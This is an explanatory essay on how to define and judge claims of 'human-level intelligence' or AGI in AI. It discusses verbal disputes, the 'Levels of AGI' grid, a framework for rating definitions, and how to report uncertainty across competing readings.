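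Ben could insist that they still haven't settled which of the two is *really* intelligence. Chalmers replies that nothing important about AI depends on the answer once the two sides agree about everything else. He says the same about vague words, even if epistemicists are right that such words have sharp but unknowable boundaries. If two people agree on a man's exact height but still argue about whether he is tall, their dispute is verbal, although one of them may be correct.

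In laws, contracts and promises, which Chalmers gives as examples, the meaning of a word can decide what people owe each other. When Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, the companies could not simply drop the term. Chalmers adds that words such as "terrorism" affect people's attitudes whatever definition a philosopher chooses. "Human-level intelligence" may have a similar effect on investors and voters.

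Ann and Ben may therefore also be arguing about how people *should* use the term. Philosophers use the name metalinguistic negotiation for arguments in which a speaker uses a word to express a view about what it ought to mean, and López de Sa (2017) discusses them in *Featured Philosopher*. If Ben won't apply the term because he fears that companies will trust AI too much, he and Ann would do better to discuss that fear directly.

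The test can go wrong when a language has too few other words. In a language whose only moral word was "good", banning that word would leave people unable to express a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks this happens in English only with very basic concepts, and there are plenty of ways to describe what AI can do without the word "intelligence". The result also depends on who is arguing, since one pair of people may disagree only about the word while another pair disagrees about the facts.

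*(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that anyone who calls a careful philosophical debate merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof. The exchange in *Nature* supports this caution. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors accused the yes side of changing the meaning of "AGI", but they also claimed that current systems struggle with long tasks. That second claim can be stated without the term "AGI", and METR's results were relevant to it.

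### The grid in "Levels of AGI"

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to give qualified answers. It classifies AI systems by how well they perform and by whether their abilities are narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None by AI | Calculator software | An online service where people do the work |
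| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

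Morris and colleagues define a general system's level as the minimum it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, the best language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they classed the models as "Emerging AGI". They counted only what a system can do, not how it does it, and did not require physical abilities.

The grid can show that some yes and no answers refer to different levels of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived in 2023 becomes a claim about Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues match the definition in OpenAI's Charter to Virtuoso AGI, three levels higher. A system could easily be AGI in the first sense but not the second.

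Each level is relative to *skilled* adults, so the standard depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. If nearly every adult can do the tasks, the 50th percentile of skilled adults is roughly an ordinary adult. But if the tasks include accountancy, programming and playing the violin, a Competent AGI would have to match a typical accountant, a typical programmer and a typical violinist. Hardly anyone could do that, so a system could fall short of "Competent" and still match any individual person.

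Morris and colleagues don't choose the tasks or say what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, since people also perform unevenly. But they also say testers can show that a system isn't an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't. A system that passes 99 tasks out of 100 but has no lasting memory could therefore qualify by the first standard and fail by the second. Knowing whether some tasks are compulsory would help resolve this. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality, but don't say whether a system must always pass tests of that ability to reach a level.

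"Levels of AGI" doesn't specify which tools people may use when their performance is compared with an AI's. The skill of the AI's user matters too. The paper rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but says it may be only Competent in practice because most users can't write prompts that get the best out of it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes five levels of generality instead. These levels make it easier to describe a system that does many tasks but not most, although someone still has to choose the tasks.

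The DeepMind follow-up by Burnell and colleagues, which scores ten mental faculties separately, proposes testing the whole AI system, including its built-in tools, and giving people at least the same tools. But if a test is meant to measure memory for historical events, letting both sides search the internet would make it a test of searching instead. Burnell and colleagues leave such choices to the designers of each test.

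### The June 2026 framework

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, does not add another definition of AGI. It provides a way to judge whether a definition is clear enough to settle public claims. Aguilera Briones rates each definition as low, partial or high on five questions:

1. Can competent people agree on whether a system has passed?
2. Does the definition require a wide range of abilities, fixed before anyone sees the system's results?
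3. Does it say whether the system has to set its own goals?
4. Does it specify the people or other standard used for comparison?
5. Does the rule keep the same meaning over time, so that old and new results are comparable?

He then asks who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who decides whether a system has passed, whether outsiders can check the decision, and who can change the rule. These questions don't affect the ratings, because a company with a financial interest can still write a clear definition. They are also worth asking about M in the sentence form, because a reader should know whether a company measured its own model.

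OpenAI's definition gets "partial" on all five questions. Hendrycks and colleagues' score out of 100 gets "high" for its test, range and comparison group. The grid in "Levels of AGI" gets "high" for range and for its treatment of autonomy, but only "partial" for its test, because the paper describes what a benchmark should be like without supplying one. Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the ratings, since a total would hide the differences between the definitions.

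He tests the framework on his own example, the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. A performance-based definition could support the claim if people accept the choice of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition doesn't, because it requires AI to match the adult across the whole range of abilities. The grid places current systems below Competent AGI. An economic definition gives no answer without evidence of how much work AI can take over, and Chollet's emphasis on learning new skills leads to a no.

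That last verdict is out of date because it rests on evidence from 2025, when the best entry in a contest on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24 per cent, far below Gemini Deep Think's later score. But the exercise still shows how the phrase "well-educated adult" can mislead. A listener may think of everything such a person can do, when the speaker has compared AI with that person only on selected tasks.

The framework leaves open the most important choice, which is which definition to use. It also hasn't been independently tested. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, rated them and wrote the claim, and he acknowledges that others might rate them differently.

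### How to report uncertainty

A speaker may be unsure both which reading of "human-level intelligence" to use and whether AI meets it. They may be tempted to combine the two doubts into one number. The weights and chances in this example are invented.

| Reading | Weight | Chance that AI passes |
|---|---|---|
| Matches ordinary adults on most short mental tasks at a computer | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Learns an ordinary office job as well as a typical new employee | 0.3 | 0.40 |
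| Matches ordinary adults on every mental ability that nearly all of them have | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The weighted average is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.605

The speaker who gives "a 60 per cent chance that AI has human-level intelligence" is almost certain about two of the three readings, but a listener would probably think the speaker is unsure what AI can do. Swapping the weights of 0.5 and 0.2 lowers the average to 0.335, although nothing about AI has changed. The average also doesn't help an employer who wants to know about the office job, for whom the relevant number is 0.40.

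Averaging makes sense if the weights are chances. Suppose a judge will settle a bet by drawing one of the readings at random, with chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chance that the judge will answer yes is then 0.605. But people don't choose a meaning for "human-level intelligence" by a random draw.

The average of 0.605 can even obscure a strong case for a qualified answer. If all three readings are admissible, then under supervaluationism a plain yes or no is true only if it is true on all three. The chance that the system passes on all three is at most 0.05, its chance of passing on the hardest. The chance that it fails on all three is also at most 0.05, because it has a 0.95 chance of passing on the easiest. So there is at least a 0.90 chance that neither plain answer is true.

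A qualified answer is more precise if it gives a separate probability for each reading of the question and the main reason for doubt. Burnell and colleagues identify three sources of uncertainty in test results. The tasks may be poor or too similar, the test may not measure the ability it is meant to, and a model may give different answers when it repeats the same task. More runs help only with the last problem. For the office job, a speaker could say "about 40 per cent, mainly because the tests I know of don't last a month", so the listener also knows what evidence would change the number.

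### Faults to avoid

The most serious fault is to change the reading of "human-level intelligence" in the middle of an argument. Someone might show that Astra does better than people on unfamiliar games and then conclude that it could replace an office worker, whose tasks are different. A critic makes the same mistake by saying that AI falls short of ordinary adults because it has no lasting memory and then, once a system has one, objecting that it hasn't made a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. Writing down the reading before looking at the results makes such changes easier to notice. Anyone with a good reason to change it can say so and reassess the evidence.

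Another fault is to qualify an answer so much that no result could show it to be wrong. "AI is human-level in some ways" has this fault, because even a pocket calculator is human-level in some ways. Aguilera Briones likewise writes that a definition that "cannot be failed cannot be passed". A speaker can check a qualified answer by naming a possible result that would make it false.

A new label doesn't necessarily make a qualified answer precise. Duraisamy, in the February 2026 blog post *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, calls current AI "AjoGI". The "j" stands for "jagged" and the "o" for "operational", because he judges models by what they do. His description requires expert-level ability across *many* tasks, which excludes a calculator, but it doesn't specify which tasks, which experts or how many errors a system may make. A system could therefore get much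 better or worse and still be AjoGI.

A speaker can also give too much detail. A contract may need all nine places in the sentence form, but most listeners need only those that would change what they think or do. An employer will want to know the error rate, the cost and how much supervision the system needs. A friend who asks over dinner whether AI is as intelligent as people probably doesn't want to hear about harnesses and percentiles. One could say, "AI already does many mental tasks on a computer better than most people, but without notes it can't remember next week what it learned today."
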